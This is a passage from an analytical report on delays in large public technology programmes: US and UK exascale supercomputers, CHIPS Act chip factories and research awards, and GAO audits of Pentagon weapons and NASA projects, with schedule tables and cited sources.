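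Intel got round the problem by using TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, as well as its own factories to make part of the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Ups Aurora's Performance to 2 ExaFLOPS, Engages in ZettaFLOPS Race*. This weakened the original argument for choosing Intel. Aurora's main processor, from a different Intel production line, was also late. Argonne bought a smaller machine, Polaris, with Nvidia and AMD chips so that researchers could prepare for Aurora (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and AMD-Powered Polaris Supercomputer*). In its April 2022 budget request, DOE still expected Aurora that year. Aurora passed an exaflop in 2024 and opened to researchers in January 2025, about six years after the first planned delivery date.

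Argonne's users got a machine more than five times as fast as the one they had been promised, and Intel bore some of the cost of the delay by taking a $300 million write-off in 2021. Researchers still lost years waiting for the machine. Argonne relied on Intel as main contractor, chip designer and chip manufacturer, so when Intel's factories fell behind, the laboratory could not change one part of the design without changing nearly all of it.

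Oak Ridge had a similar setback when Intel cancelled a chip that the laboratory had counted on for Titan, its 2012 machine. The laboratory switched to GPUs, which eventually led it to Frontier. It could switch because the decision came early enough and another kind of chip was available.

DOE's policy of buying machines with different designs also limited the damage, since American scientists had Frontier for 21 months before Aurora opened. But the designs were less varied than they look, because Frontier and El Capitan both use AMD chips in HPE machines. El Capitan was also late, although it did not depend on Intel. Livermore had planned to install it in 2023, but the last computing hardware arrived in May 2024, according to *El Capitan System Readiness*. It too used a new kind of chip, which combines a processor and a GPU. That November it became the world's fastest computer at 1.742 exaflops,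 according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan* (2024).

### Edinburgh

Britain's first exascale computer shows how long a government can spend planning a machine before ordering it. In the March 2023 budget the Conservative chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, announced about £900 million for an exascale computer and a separate pool of AI computing. On 9 October 2023 ministers named the University of Edinburgh as the preferred host, with installation to begin in 2025, according to *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing* (2023), published by EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre. EPCC already had a new £31 million wing for the machine.

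Labour won the general election in July 2024, and on 2 August the new government shelved the £800 million computer and £500 million for AI computing. According to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, the science department said the previous government had promised the money but never put it in the department's budget. The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. In November the science secretary, Peter Kyle, told a House of Lords committee that he had cut nothing because the programme "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024).

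On funding alone, Kyle has the stronger argument, because an underspend in one year would not have paid for an £800 million machine. The university had nevertheless built a room for it, relying on the promise. Measuring the project's duration from the 2023 budget would mean counting from an announcement for which no money had been appropriated.

The government revived the Edinburgh supercomputer project on 11 June 2025 with up to £750 million (EPCC, *University set to host £750m National Supercomputer*, 2025). EPCC's director writes that this sum also covers electricity, staff and the last parts of the data centre, and that many suppliers at first mistook it for the price of the computer (Parsons, *A new national supercomputer for Edinburgh*). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, puts the budget for the computer itself at £300 million to £330 million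 (*UKRI-5244 Next National Supercomputing Service*, 2025). In October 2025, UKRI planned to invite bids in February 2026 and sign a contract by September 2026.

It missed both dates. On 30 July 2026, in a notice published by the Cabinet Office (2026), UKRI declared the contract exempt from Britain's normal procurement law, citing new government guidance on national security. UKRI started a separate procurement at about the same time. Builders had begun extending the computer room in June and were due to finish in autumn 2027 (EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026)). They had completed the frame by September.

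| Date | Position | Expected start of service |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Edinburgh named as host | 2025 |
| August 2024 | Shelved | None |
| After the June 2025 revival | Up to £750 million promised | Summer 2027 |
| Autumn 2026 | Bids invited; winner due early 2027 | First quarter of 2028 |

The project was shelved for ten months, but the expected start has moved by more than two years. The 2025 date may never have been realistic, since the government had not chosen a supplier. The most recent slip, of about half a year, matches the delay in inviting bids. The service is now due to open five years after the first announcement and a little over two and a half years after the revival. If the date holds, the revived project will have taken about as long as those in other countries, though the winning bidder will have only about a year to deliver and test the machine.

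UKRI decided to close Britain's current national supercomputer, ARCHER2, in November 2026, more than 12 months before its replacement arrives. In EPCC (2026), the centre's director calls the decision inexplicable. Some researchers can move their work to Isambard-AI in Bristol, a newer machine designed mainly for AI. Scientists have at least used the wait to port many common programs to GPUs.

The table of lags omits the first Aurora and the first Edinburgh machine because neither was built. Their omission is another case of the unfinished-case bias. Two cancellations are a substantial share beside six machines, although both projects later returned in another form.

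### Why the lags are regular

A supercomputing centre mostly needs a larger version of what it already has, whereas Apollo's engineers had to find out how to land on the Moon and the genome project's planners needed machines that did not exist. Al Geist, Frontier's chief technology officer, described the route to exascale as "a series of incremental steps". Staff know how to write a specification, cool a room and find a faulty part, and buyer and seller agree to measure success with the algebra test. Chip makers also develop most of the technology for other customers, which spreads the cost and the risk.

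Steady funding also matters. The Department of Energy approved the need for the successors to Aurora and Frontier in May 2023, a month after Frontier opened, according to its *2023 Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee Facilities Charge* (2023). Britain has funded each national machine separately, which Parsons blames for repeated delays in replacing them. The government now plans a rolling ten-year strategy.

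Measured from the start of the programme, national supercomputers take seven to ten years, close to Apollo's eight. They do better when measured from the contract, arriving two to six years later, and their delivery times vary little. This regularity is partly because each purchase inherits a building, a workforce and users from the one before, which a new programme cannot do. Even with this experience, the machines at Argonne and Livermore, which used new chips, came late.

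Buyers can get machines sooner if they accept products already on sale. In October 2025 DOE announced a group of new machines in partnership with chip and computer companies, including an AI cluster at Oak Ridge called Lux that was scheduled for early 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. That schedule leaves no time for a new building or a new chip. Los Alamos said that funding for another group of machines there depended on future appropriations, the American Institute of Physics reported.

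The timelines of the six machines do not show how long it takes to set up a new kind of facility. Oak Ridge needed 25 more megawatts and could bring them from an existing substation to an existing hall. A government that wants hundreds of megawatts on an empty site must first obtain land, planning permission and a grid connection, then hire people to run the centre and find users for it.

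## Chip factories funded by the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act, which became law in August 2022, gave the US Department of Commerce $39 billion to subsidise chip factories and $11 billion for chip research. The American share of the world's chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 37 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 2022, and no factory in the country made the most advanced processors at commercial scale. Private companies own the subsidised factories, pay most of the cost and decide when to build, so the government has less control over the schedule than NASA had over Apollo's.

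The first subsidised factory began commercial production a little over two years after the law passed, a shorter time than any of the national supercomputers took. But its owner, the Taiwanese company TSMC, had started building it before Congress approved the money. Companies expect the factories they planned later to open between 2027 and 2030.

### From the law to the first award

Congress authorised the subsidies in a January 2021 defence law but did not fund them until the CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022. The award dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

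| Step | Date | Months after the law |
|---|---|---|
| First call for applications | February 2023 | 6 |
| First preliminary agreement (BAE Systems) | December 2023 | 16 |
| First final award (Polar Semiconductor) | September 2024 | 25 |
| First factory certified complete (TSMC) | June 2025 | 34 |

NASA signed the contract for Apollo's main spacecraft three months after its appropriation. Commerce took 25 months, partly because it had to set up an office, write a strategy and choose among 103 applications, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025). Officials gave most weight to economic and national security. They signed a non-binding preliminary agreement with each promising applicant, then checked its finances, customers and construction plans and negotiated final terms. In 2024 one applicant complained that the awards had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected".

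The first 19 companies to receive final awards waited a median of five months after their preliminary agreements. Eighteen got them between 15 November 2024 and 17 January 2025, after the presidential election and before Donald Trump took office. The approaching change of government probably sped up the negotiations. The six companies that signed preliminary agreements before May 2024 waited seven to almost 12 months, while the four that signed in October and November 2024 waited ten to 14 weeks. Size explains some of the difference, since the early group included the biggest awards, but BAE Systems waited longest, for one of the smallest awards ($36 million).

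The five-month median is biased because it leaves out unfinished cases. When the Congressional Research Service checked in June 2026, 12 other companies had preliminary agreements but no final award. GAO counted awards to two of them, Bosch and Powerex, by mid-July. The other ten had been offered a total of about $1.3 billion.

### Payment by milestone

Commerce pays for work that a company has already done. Each contract lists milestones, such as finishing a building, installing and testing equipment, or reaching a minimum level of production. The company pays its builders with its own money and sends Commerce proof of each milestone it reaches. Commerce checks the proof, then pays the sum attached to that milestone. Among the awards made by July 2025, the median covered 14.2 percent of a project's expected capital cost. On a $10 billion factory, that would be about $1.4 billion, and the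 company might spend several billion dollars before receiving any of it.

Because the payments trail the construction, a low spend-out rate does not by itself mean that builders are behind schedule.

Three kinds of date apply to the work:

| Date | What happens if the company misses it |
|---|---|
| Anticipated completion date of a milestone | Nothing; the company can still collect the payment |
| Due date of a milestone | The company loses the payment for that milestone |
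| Clawback date of the whole project | Commerce may demand back money it has already paid |

By April 2026 the Commerce Department had paid $13.1 billion, or 42 percent, of the $31.2 billion it had awarded in direct funding, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). More than half of the payments went to Intel, on terms that no other company had.

| April 2026 | Awarded ($ billion) | Paid ($ billion) | Share paid |
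|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 7.9 | 7.9 | 100% |
| All other companies | 23.3 | 5.2 | 22% |
| Total | 31.2 | 13.1 | 42% |

The 22 percent is a better measure of the milestone system's progress three years and eight months after the law was passed. Progress had been slow since July 2025, when the other companies had received about $3.8 billion. Payments should speed up, because most projects are due to be completed in 2027 or later.

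By April 2026, Commerce had paid companies other than Intel for 24 milestones, and another 125 of their milestones were still in progress. GAO reported that companies had met every due date so far, but this is a weak test because none of the 125 unfinished milestones had reached its due date. Companies had finished only about half of the 24 by their anticipated dates, and nine of the unfinished milestones had already passed theirs.

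Even those figures leave out some delay. One company persuaded the Commerce Department to delay the completion of two projects by two years, in return for adding a third project elsewhere that it could open sooner. The contract's dates were changed to match, so neither project counts as late, and the two-year delay is visible only by comparison with the original contract.

### Intel's shares

In November 2024 Intel received the largest direct award, $7.865 billion, for six projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. In August 2025 the Trump administration changed the terms and took a 9.9 percent stake in the company. In exchange, the government agreed to release $8.9 billion, which included the $5.7 billion still unpaid from the factory award and $3.2 billion from a separate programme to make chips for the military and intelligence agencies.

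Commerce also removed the milestones that Intel had not yet reached. Under the new terms, it would treat the projects as complete once Intel had spent the amount of the award on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so all six projects immediately counted as complete, including the Ohio factory, which Intel does not expect to open until 2030. Commerce no longer requires Intel to report progress on the old milestones, so the public has lost its main way to check on projects that account for a quarter of the money awarded.

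The exchange has been profitable for the government so far. GAO valued the stake at $8.9 billion when the government acquired it and at about $44.6 billion in July 2026. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to discourage the company from selling its factories, and the government can take a further 5 percent if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business. These terms may keep Intel making chips in the United States, but they do little to make it build by a particular date, which was the purpose of the milestones.

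### Promised and current opening dates

For a chip factory, first capability is the start of commercial production, when customers can buy its chips. The four largest recipients of CHIPS Act funding have all changed the dates they first gave.

| Factory | Announced | First promised | Current date | Years from the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first | May 2020 | 2024 | In production since late 2024 | 2.3 |
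| TSMC, Arizona, second | December 2022 | 2026 | Second half of 2027 | about 5 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas, first | November 2021 | 2024 | 2027 | about 5 |
| Intel, Ohio | January 2022 | 2025 | 2030 | about 8 |
| Micron, New York, first | October 2022 | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | about 8 |

The average slip for the five is a little over two years, and it may grow, since four of them have yet to open.

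TSMC warned in July 2023 that its first factory would slip to 2025 because it could not find enough workers skilled in installing chipmaking equipment. Local construction unions opposed its plan to bring workers from Taiwan until the two sides reached an agreement that December. Focus Taiwan reported that the factory started commercial production in the fourth quarter of 2024, so it just met its original 2024 target.

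The second Arizona factory was delayed for a different reason. In January 2024 TSMC postponed it by at least a year, citing uncertainty about its federal award, among other things. TSMC later planned to start production in 2028, then moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted more AI chips. According to Focus Taiwan, construction was finished by April 2026, leaving more than a year to install and adjust the equipment.

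Samsung's delay has been longer. In December 2023 it moved full production in Taylor from 2024 to 2025, and industry media linked the change to the slow arrival of federal money. But the date has moved by two more years since Samsung received its final award in December 2024, so the wait for the award cannot fully explain the delay. In July 2026 the company still expected the factory to begin operating that year, according to The Korea Times (2026). *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) reports that by November the company was preparing for trial runs in the second half of December, with commercial production in 2027. A 2026 opening date would therefore refer to trial runs.

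Intel first promised its Ohio factory for 2025 and later moved the date to 2026. In February 2025, three months after it received its final award, it postponed the opening to 2030 and blamed market demand. It later said it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. Comparing Intel with TSMC suggests that customers matter more than subsidies once a company has its award. Both companies had signed contracts with Commerce, but TSMC sped up when orders for AI chips rose, while Intel slowed down for lack of orders.

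The local county government blamed Micron's delay on shortages of labour and supplies. Micron also lost time to a federal environmental review, which it needed because it planned to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands. Congress had exempted many subsidised factories from such reviews in 2024, but the exemption did not cover Micron's plan. Builders started work in January 2026, after Micron had postponed the opening by about two years. Micron said it had based the new date on how long factories elsewhere had taken, including TSMC's in Arizona.

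GAO estimates that a new factory takes two to five years to become operational, including permits, construction, utility connections and equipment. Micron's new schedule of four and a half years from the start of construction is near the top of that range. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a completely new manufacturing process, building the capacity and reaching volume production now takes five to seven years. TSMC avoids much of that wait in Arizona by using processes it first developed in Taiwan.

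GAO found that, of the 40 projects with awards by July 2025, companies expected to finish 15 by the end of 2027 and another 12 in 2028. The median project was therefore due about six years after the law passed, and the last milestone was October 2033, more than 11 years after. Projects start producing before these completion dates, because the final milestone often requires a minimum level of production. TSMC's first factory was selling chips at least five months before Commerce certified it as complete.

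### What the companies would have built anyway

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory more than two years before the CHIPS Act and began construction in 2021. Samsung and Intel also announced their projects before the law. Intel broke ground on Fab 52 in Arizona, which was also subsidised, in September 2021 and opened it in October 2025. The programme's appropriation lag of 2.3 years therefore mostly reflects work that was already under way. TSMC's first factory took about four and a half years from its announcement.

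The companies did have subsidies in mind, however. In its 2020 announcement, TSMC cited a commitment of support from the federal government and Arizona. Congress authorised the subsidies in January 2021, and that June the Senate passed a bill that would have funded them. A company that expected the money to follow had good reason to choose an American site before the final vote.

The best evidence of this effect comes from hiring. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, compared employment in counties affected by the Act with employment in other counties. Its two research designs gave gains of 110 and 180 jobs per affected county. Nationwide, it estimated 15,000 to 16,000 extra jobs in the chip industry and 15,000 to 30,000 in related sectors. It found that the gains began when the Senate passed its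 bill, 14 months before the CHIPS Act became law.

The job estimate for the chip industry has stayed the same between versions of the research, but the estimate for related sectors has changed. In Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight*, Verhoogen had earlier put the number of indirect jobs at 28,000 to 35,000. The researchers describe their national totals as rough calculations, and they found mixed evidence on total employment and output in the affected counties.

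The worldwide chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 could also explain the timing, since chipmakers might have hired more people in 2021 to meet demand even if the Senate had done nothing. Comparing counties removes the effect of economy-wide changes, but the shortage most affected the same places as the Act. The gains began sharply in June 2021, which favours the subsidy explanation but does not rule out the shortage. Not all of the hiring lasted. Employment in the industry stayed between about 200,000 and 205,000 through 2024 and dropped to about 190,000 by early 2025, according to NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act*. The drop came as Commerce was signing the final awards.

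Hiring, like spending, is an input, and extra workers in 2021 do not show that a factory opened earlier than it otherwise would have. The Act probably sped up TSMC's first factory only slightly, since the company had set its opening date in 2020. It may have somewhat delayed the second, because TSMC cited uncertainty about the award when it postponed that factory. The strongest case for the Act is that, without it, companies would have built some of the later factories in Asia or not at all.

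Waiting for a subsidy can delay a project, as it did at GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker. The company committed to a second factory in Malta, New York, in July 2021, but local media reported six months later that it was waiting for Congress to pass the CHIPS Act before submitting construction plans. Its final award, in November 2024, included $955 million for a Malta project called Fab 8.2. In October 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to move up to $955 million of the award to modernising and expanding the company's existing sites in New York and Vermont, according to Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment*. That matches the amount for Fab 8.2, so the new factory appears to have lost its subsidy more than five years after the company committed to building it.

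In addition to direct awards, the CHIPS Act created a tax credit worth 25 percent of what a company spends on building and equipping a factory, and Congress raised it to 35 percent in 2025. That is more than twice the median direct award as a share of cost, and GAO's payment figures exclude the credit. Only factories whose construction begins before 31 December 2026 qualify. This deadline is probably one reason Samsung plans to start building its second Taylor factory at the end of 2026, although it does not expect production there until 2030.

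TSMC has increased its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $265 billion, including $100 billion added in July 2026. Its direct award of $6.6 billion equals about 10 percent of the original plan but only 2.5 percent of the new one. Demand for AI chips, the tax credit and the threat of tariffs must explain much of the increase. When an analyst asked for the schedule, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, replied that it would depend on the market.

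### The research programme

By July 2026, the Commerce Department had spent $506.8 million of the $11 billion that the CHIPS Act provided for research, or about 5 percent. Of that, $347.3 million went to projects at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that runs the programme, and $79.2 million went to administration. Only $16.1 million had gone to outside researchers whose awards were still in force.

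The centrepiece was to be a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities could share expensive equipment and test new designs. Between November 2023 and January 2025 Commerce signed agreements worth $7.4 billion with Natcast, a new non-profit, to run the centre. Natcast signed up 200 members and planned three facilities. One, for research on the extreme ultraviolet light that prints the smallest features on chips, was already hiring staff and buying equipment.

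In August 2025 Commerce cancelled the award after consulting the Department of Justice. It had concluded that Natcast's creation broke federal law and that the agreement was therefore void. Natcast laid off its entire staff the next month. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid, but $64.1 million had been spent on costs such as leases. GAO estimated that the change also lost at least two years of planning.

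Commerce also cancelled two smaller awards, $285 million for an institute on computer simulations of chip factories and $100 million for research on packaging, the step that connects finished chips to each other and to a device. This brought the total cancelled to $7.8 billion, or 71 percent of the research appropriation. Two more packaging awards were on hold in July 2026. Researchers on one of them had completed milestones for ten months without any payment, then stopped work.

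Natcast's agreement was an obligation, but it did not survive a change of administration. The Congressional Research Service, however, found no factory award that Commerce had publicly withdrawn or reduced by July 2026. The factory companies had their own money, customers and construction sites, and most could have kept building for a while without federal support. Natcast had only one funder and had not yet opened anything. A new institution is most vulnerable to a change of government in its first years, when it has spent little and few people depend on it.

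In April 2026 Commerce published a new charter under which it would run the centre itself. A month later officials told GAO that they had not yet discussed the charter with the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation, which are due to take part. GAO recommended a plan with a timetable, and Commerce agreed to produce one. More than four years after the appropriation, the centre has no date for first capability.

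Commerce now gives research money directly to companies and often takes shares in return. By July 2026 it had made three awards totalling $900 million, including $500 million to SandboxAQ for using AI to find new chipmaking materials. Jamison (2026), in *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives*, reported further letters of intent that month. Final awards have followed quickly:

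| Month in 2026 | Recipient | Final award |
|---|---|---|
| September | GlobalFoundries, for quantum computing chips | $375 million |
| October | Four companies, for power chips and materials | up to $389 million |
| November | Atom Computing, for quantum computing | up to $100 million |
| November | Diraq, for quantum computing | up to $38 million |

These four announcements, worth up to $902 million, come from Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries finalises $375 million CHIPS award* (2026) and *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026), and NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* (2026) and *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026). GlobalFoundries must reach milestones over five years to collect its money. The new awards may produce useful technology, but GAO noted that Commerce had not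 explained how the first of them would help create the shared centre that Congress required.

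## Audits of defence and space programmes

Histories of single programmes are mostly about famous ones. An audit of a whole portfolio covers every programme above a set cost, including refuelling ships, landing craft and radar upgrades little known outside the military. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has published 24 annual audits of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes and 18 annual audits of NASA's major projects. In July 2026 it reported that a major weapon takes just over 12 years on average from the start of its programme to first use, and that 18 NASA projects had a combined delay of 14 years.

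### Twelve years to first use

GAO's weapons audit covers 104 programmes, on which the Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion. Of these, 75 are major acquisition programmes, which generally cost more than $1 billion to develop or more than $4.5 billion to buy. Another 23 use a fast-track procedure, and six have not formally begun. GAO leaves out classified programmes and the national missile defence system, which has no long-term schedule to measure against.

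GAO measures the length of most programmes from the Pentagon's approval of full-scale engineering, and of ship programmes from the contract for the detailed design. A service can declare initial operational capability when it has only a small part of the equipment. The Air Force declared it for the F-15EX fighter in July 2024, after eight aircraft had arrived. The Space Force declared it for a pair of weather satellites in April 2025 with only one in orbit, and did not expect that satellite to reach full capability until September 2026.

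GAO's 12-year average combines achieved dates with planned ones. The 60 programmes with either kind of date average 137 months, or 11.4 years. This is below the published figure, so GAO probably used a slightly different set of programmes or dates.

The average Pentagon weapons programme takes 12 years in total, and its delay is nearer three years. The headline of Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) wrongly gives the full length as the delay. In the 2024 edition of its annual weapons assessment, GAO found that programmes already in use had planned to take eight years on average and had taken 11.

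GAO expects the average to rise, because many of the planned dates look out of date. The average also omits six programmes that have no current dates and are working out new ones. In the past year, only two of the programmes that GAO examined closely delayed their initial capability by more than 12 months. But eight others postponed the tests or production decisions that have to come first, and most of them did not change the final date. Officially, the Navy's Columbia-class submarine is six months late, although the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. In 2025, GAO found that 24 of the 30 major programmes still to deliver had already postponed their dates, and five of the other six had joined the standard procedure within the previous three years.

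### Are weapons getting slower?

According to GAO, programmes that had not yet delivered in 2024 were planned to take a little over ten years on average. The average for major programmes rose by 18 months to almost 12 years in 2025, and passed 12 years in 2026.

Delays to existing programmes can explain only part of the 2025 jump. Raising the average of 60 programmes by 18 months would require a combined 90 years of new delay, and GAO named only six programmes that had slipped by about a year or more since its last audit. The rest of the rise probably came from changes to the list. Some programmes had moved from the fast track, and GAO counts those from the start of their fast-track work, which lengthens their recorded durations. Programmes also join and leave the list every year.

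*Acquisition Cycle Time* (Tate, 2016), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, examined about 100 defence programmes and parts of programmes. The median time to initial capability had been about eight years since the late 1980s, with no trend for aircraft, ships, ground vehicles or space systems. Only the programmes with the largest procurement budgets had become slower. Congress and the press pay most attention to these, which may be why people believe the whole system has slowed.

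*Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs* (Dwyer, 2020) covers more than 200 programmes begun since the early 1960s. It came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Among completed programmes, Dwyer found no relation between when a programme started and how long it took, and concluded that buying weapons was no slower than it used to be.

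Unfinished-case bias weakens that conclusion. A 2020 study would count a programme begun in 2012 as completed only if it had taken eight years or less, so a real slowdown might not show up. Programmes still under way had a longer median time than completed ones, by more than chance would explain, even after Dwyer removed those begun in roughly the previous five years. Dwyer suggested that unusually many very slow programmes might have been active at the time.

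| Study | Programmes counted | Time to initial capability |
|---|---|---|
| Tate | About 100, by year of first use | Median about 8 years |
| Dwyer | More than 200, finished or begun before fiscal 2015 | Mean 6.9 years, median 6.6 |
| GAO, 2024 | Major programmes still to deliver | Mean over 10 years |
| GAO, 2025 | Major programmes, delivered or not | Mean almost 12 years |
| GAO, 2026 | Major programmes, delivered or not | Mean just over 12 years |

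Differences in counting explain much of the gap between 7 and 12 years. Dwyer treated upgrades and variants as separate programmes, which are quicker because they start from an existing design, and timed some of them only from their approval for production. GAO's list of active programmes also over-represents slow ones.

The evidence suggests that, up to the late 2010s, a typical weapon programme took seven or eight years, with no clear trend, while a few very expensive ones took much longer. Neither study covers the years in which GAO's average rose, so a recent slowdown remains possible.

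Dwyer also tested whether bigger budgets made programmes faster. Programmes begun while the defence budget was rising took 9.6 months longer on average than those begun while it was falling, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This does not show that more money has no effect on speed, because until first use a programme draws mainly on the Pentagon's research budget, which has been much steadier than the total defence budget.

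Dwyer found that programmes begun when the Defense Secretary's office closely supervised the armed services reached first use 15.6 months sooner than those begun when it left more to the services. Other things also differed between those periods, so the supervision may not have caused the whole difference. Most recent reforms have taken the opposite approach, trying to speed up programmes by reducing central control.

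### Optimistic schedules

Tate argues that many programmes are late because their schedules were never realistic. The Army set a delivery date for its Ground Combat Vehicle before anyone had a design concept, and later abandoned the vehicle. To measure optimism, Tate compared each programme's first estimate with the average for its type. If aircraft take eight years on average and a new aircraft programme is scheduled to take six, its optimism is (8 − 6)/8, or 25 percent. Programmes with more optimistic estimates overran by more, and on average the overrun was larger than the optimism.

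Dwyer repeated the exercise with more programmes and found a much weaker effect. In Dwyer's equation, a programme with an exactly average estimate takes about 25 percent longer than planned, and one that is 10 percent optimistic takes about 26 percent longer. The optimism adds only about one and a half percentage points, and it explains about 3 percent of the variation between programmes. Part of the relationship also comes from using the first estimate to calculate both optimism and overrun, so a low estimate raises both even if the estimates are random.

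Planners can still learn from these figures, because overruns were common whatever the estimate. The programmes in Dwyer's study overran their schedules by an average of 31 percent and a median of 15 percent.

### The five-year fast track

In a defence law for fiscal 2016, Congress created a quicker route called the middle tier of acquisition. Programmes that can build a working prototype or start supplying equipment within five years are freed from much of the usual paperwork. The 23 large programmes now using this route have a combined budget of at least $49 billion.

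The fast track suits technology that already works. Engineers rate a technology's maturity on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in use). GAO counts a technology as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, or at level 6 for satellites, because testing in space is difficult. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the fast track with technology below these levels, some of it at level 3 or 4. The Pentagon's rules do not clearly forbid this. Another 11 programmes started without identifying which new technologies they depended on.

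In 2025 GAO looked at seven programmes that had started with technology as low as level 3, 4 or 5 and had used up their five years. None had moved into production. Of four programmes that started without new technology, only one went into production. Another went into further development, one moved to a procedure for software, and the fourth was split in two.

The fast track's best case is the F-15EX. It began in September 2019 with mature technology and a design that the manufacturer was already selling abroad, and it reached initial capability in four years and ten months. The Air Force also began work on new engines for the B-52 bomber on the fast track, but it moved the programme to the standard procedure and now expects initial capability 14 years after the start. The Army has spent eight years on a headset that overlays information on a soldier's view. According to GAO, the contractor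 made nearly 10,000 headsets in two versions, and the Army will store them because they do not meet soldiers' needs.

In 2020 Dwyer warned that the five-year limit was unrealistic for most major weapons other than vehicles, because the average programme had never met it. The later record supports that warning. Even programmes that finish on time may need years more work. Erin Carson of GAO told the Naval Postgraduate School symposium in 2026 that six of 15 fast-track programmes with plans for an initial capability expected several more years of development after the fast track ended.

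### Mature technology first

GAO recommends that a programme start only with mature technologies, while the Pentagon develops the others separately. The programme should first deliver a minimum viable product, the smallest set of functions that users find worth having. Engineers should add more functions in later versions, using what they learn from the people who operate the first version. Managers should review the case for the product at least every six months, so that they can drop a failing technology before spending much on it.

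In July 2026 GAO recommended that the Pentagon write the rule on mature technology into its policies for fast programmes. The Pentagon agreed but has not yet made the change.

The remedy comes mainly from GAO's study of 14 companies, which it chose partly because they were innovative and financially successful. This weakens the evidence, because companies that used the same methods and failed would not have qualified. The Pentagon has few cases of its own, since only 16 of the 48 weapon programmes that GAO asked were building or planning a minimum product that met GAO's standard.

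The Space Development Agency has partly followed the remedy by launching military communications satellites in batches and improving each batch. It launched the first 42 satellites of its first operational batch in September and October 2025, a year late, and planned to have them in service in early 2027. GAO objects that the agency went ahead before its earlier demonstration satellites had shown all the basic functions.

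The evidence for starting with mature technology is stronger, because several kinds of study agree. Dwyer found that programmes starting at the production stage, most of which were upgrades, were significantly faster than those starting at full-scale engineering. Tate reports that Gene Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation scored space probes for complexity and found that more complex probes took longer to develop. Nearly all the failures happened when NASA tried to launch faster than a probe's complexity allowed. Tate also found that weapons with more new technologies took longer, though there were too few cases for a firm result.

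Projects that start with mature technology are faster partly because they tend to be easier. A 2011 review of Army purchasing, which Tate cites, advised planners to allow six to 11 years from the decision to develop a new system to the start of production, even if every technology in it was proven.

### NASA's 14 years of delay

NASA sets a project's cost and schedule baseline only near the end of preliminary design, by which time engineers should have finished developing the technology. GAO's *NASA* (2026) covers 36 projects that cost more than $250 million each. Of the 18 that have a baseline and are in development, only two reported a new delay during the year, of one month each.

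Even so, the combined delay of the projects in development rose from 13.1 years to 14.

| Change since the 2025 audit | Months |
|---|---|
| New delays to an experimental aircraft and a radar satellite | +2 |
| Early launch of a solar-system probe | −3 |
| Departure of two finished projects that had been ahead of schedule | +12 |
| Total | +11 |

The current projects were, on balance, a month quicker than a year earlier, but the total delay rose because two projects that finished early had left the portfolio. The Orion capsule, the experimental aircraft and the radar satellite have all flown, and they account for 9.5 of the 14 years of delay. When they leave NASA's portfolio in 2027, the total will fall by about two thirds even if no remaining project speeds up.

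A few projects cause a large share of NASA's problems, much as Tate found for weapons. GAO's *NASA* (2025) reported that three of 53 projects since 2009 caused almost half of the total cost overruns, while most of the projects that finished development avoided significant overruns.

The small delays GAO reported this year also leave out some problems. NASA was reviewing the dates of five of the six Artemis-related projects after changing its plans for the Moon, so GAO had to use their old estimates. Gateway, the lunar station that NASA has paused, therefore shows no new delay. Two important demonstrations for the lunar lander were already more than a year late, but the baseline included enough spare time to absorb the delay.

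NASA's record is consistent with GAO's advice to settle the technology first. It cannot prove the advice right, because an agency can more easily keep a promise it makes late and with spare time built in. The audit measures how far NASA missed its promises, so a project that took 15 years, as promised, would count as on time.

### The years before a programme starts

Neither audit measures the appropriation lag. Congress normally pays for early work on a weapon's technology before the Pentagon approves full-scale engineering, so counting from the first large appropriation would usually give more than 12 years. Sometimes the money comes after a programme starts. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle joined the fast track in 2018, but the Army first obligated money for it in 2021, and the Pentagon counts the five years from then.

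GAO's remedy is to require engineers to finish developing a technology before a programme starts. This would widen the gap between the programme's measured length and the full time needed to deliver a weapon, because more of the work would happen before the programme began. Soldiers would get the weapon sooner only if that earlier work also went faster.

Cancellations hide even more time, because the count restarts with each new attempt. The Navy's next frigate will be its third attempt at a small warship, according to GAO. The Marine Corps began trying to buy a fast, long-range amphibious troop carrier in 1995, and its first programme was cancelled. When Tate wrote in 2016, the Marines had waited 21 years and did not expect the vehicle before 2025.

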